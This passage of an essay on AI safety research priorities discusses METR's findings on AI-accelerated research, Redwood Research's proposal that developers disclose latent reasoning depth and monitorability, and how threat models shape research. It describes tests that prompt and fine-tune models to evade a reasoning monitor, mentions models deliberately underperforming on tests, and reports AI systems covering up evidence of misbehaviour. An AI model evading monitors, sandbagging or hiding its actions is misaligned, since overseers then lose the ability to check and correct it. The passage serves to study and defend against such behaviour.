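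Anthropic's own assessments also lagged. In May, METR criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR later found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Days before METR published that finding, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress, though Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already had.

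The reactions also illustrate that a trend should change people's beliefs less if they foresaw it. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, so a result near 2 times should change his beliefs a good deal. Mowshowitz had expected something like it and changed his beliefs only slightly.

### Redwood's disclosure proposal and its cost

Outsiders could get earlier warning if developers reported on models before releasing them. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) makes three requests of AI companies:

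- Report, with outside verification, how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. Redwood suggests publishing the spread of opaque serial depth across models, perhaps as multiples of an open model's depth.
- Share evidence about how readable their models' reasoning is, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own tests. This would happen about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increases depth.
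- Publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, and indicate how much they invest in designs that could reduce it.

The reports would cover general-purpose models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Covering prototypes is the proposal's main advantage over a system card written at release. A company also loses less by abandoning a prototype than a finished product.

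In the outside tests, testers would give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, then ask it to complete both without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. If a simple request failed, they would improve the prompt and then fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Some fine-tuning is necessary because a model might deliberately do badly on the test.

Redwood concedes that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property but believes the public interest outweighs this. Interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false claims to the outside party, could be enough for verification without exposing the whole design.

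METR's study shows how seriously a developer may take the drawbacks of disclosure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is about safety as well as profit, because faster competitors would leave everyone less time.

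That argument applies less strongly to a single depth figure than to a detailed account of what makes research faster. Still, competitors would infer from a sudden increase that a rival considered latent reasoning worth scaling up, and some would copy it. Companies could limit what competitors learn by reporting depth in broad bands. Even very broad bands would reveal the earlier example of a model with 1,000 latent steps, which was about 300 times as deep as the deepest open model that reasons in text. But they would hide a change from one loop to two, and doubling depth may increase unseen reasoning several times over. Redwood's alternative measure would help there because it compares the growth in what models can do without written reasoning with the growth in their overall ability, which shows the effect without revealing the design.

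### What the updates imply for research

Beliefs about the kind of AI that will be dangerous affect which safety research is worth doing. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk* asks whether work on language models (LLMs) would still help if the first AI capable of taking over were not a language model. It describes how researchers could apply the work directly, for example by reusing tests of behaviour, or use well-aligned LLMs to help train and oversee the new system.

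A comment on the same post sorts research by what it assumes about the AI system. Monitoring the chain of thought requires a model that reasons in text. Much other alignment work requires only that the system learns, and much of the work on AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it has bad aims, requires only that the system is a program running on a computer. If the chance that the first dangerous systems will reason in readable text falls from 80% to 60%, then, other things being equal, the expected value of better methods for reading that text falls by a quarter, while control work keeps its value. That estimate may not hold, because the same fall makes it more urgent to persuade developers to keep text-based reasoning while they still can.

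Some researchers instead prepare for a particular successor. *My research agenda and work* describes an attempt to predict the first transformative AI in enough detail to foresee how its alignment might fail. The predicted system is a language model with humanlike additions. This approach could produce much more specific safeguards than general control work, but those safeguards would lose much of their value if the prediction were wrong. The indicators therefore matter more to this agenda than to most.

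Which work is most useful also depends on which of the three threat models becomes more likely. If reward-seeking does, it is more valuable to repair scorers and to run tests like those of Højmark and colleagues, which change what a model believes about its grader. If goal misgeneralisation does, developers need more varied environments and tests in situations that training left out. If scheming becomes more likely, or just harder to detect, they need safeguards that work without the model's cooperation.

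Research can also aim for evidence that changes beliefs more than the indicators do. Suppose an experiment would give a certain result 80% of the time if a threat model is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. Starting from a belief of 20%, that result raises the belief to 67% and its absence lowers it to 5%, compared with 33% and 12.5% for the indicator in the first example. One candidate experiment is to give impossible tasks, like those in the Hugging Face incident, to checkpoints that differ only in how much RL they have had. Another is to repeat the emergent misalignment experiments with and without the synthetic documents, at a scale closer to frontier training.

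Methods for detecting misaligned behaviour already need work, whichever threat model is right. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier that month, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure, because systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour.
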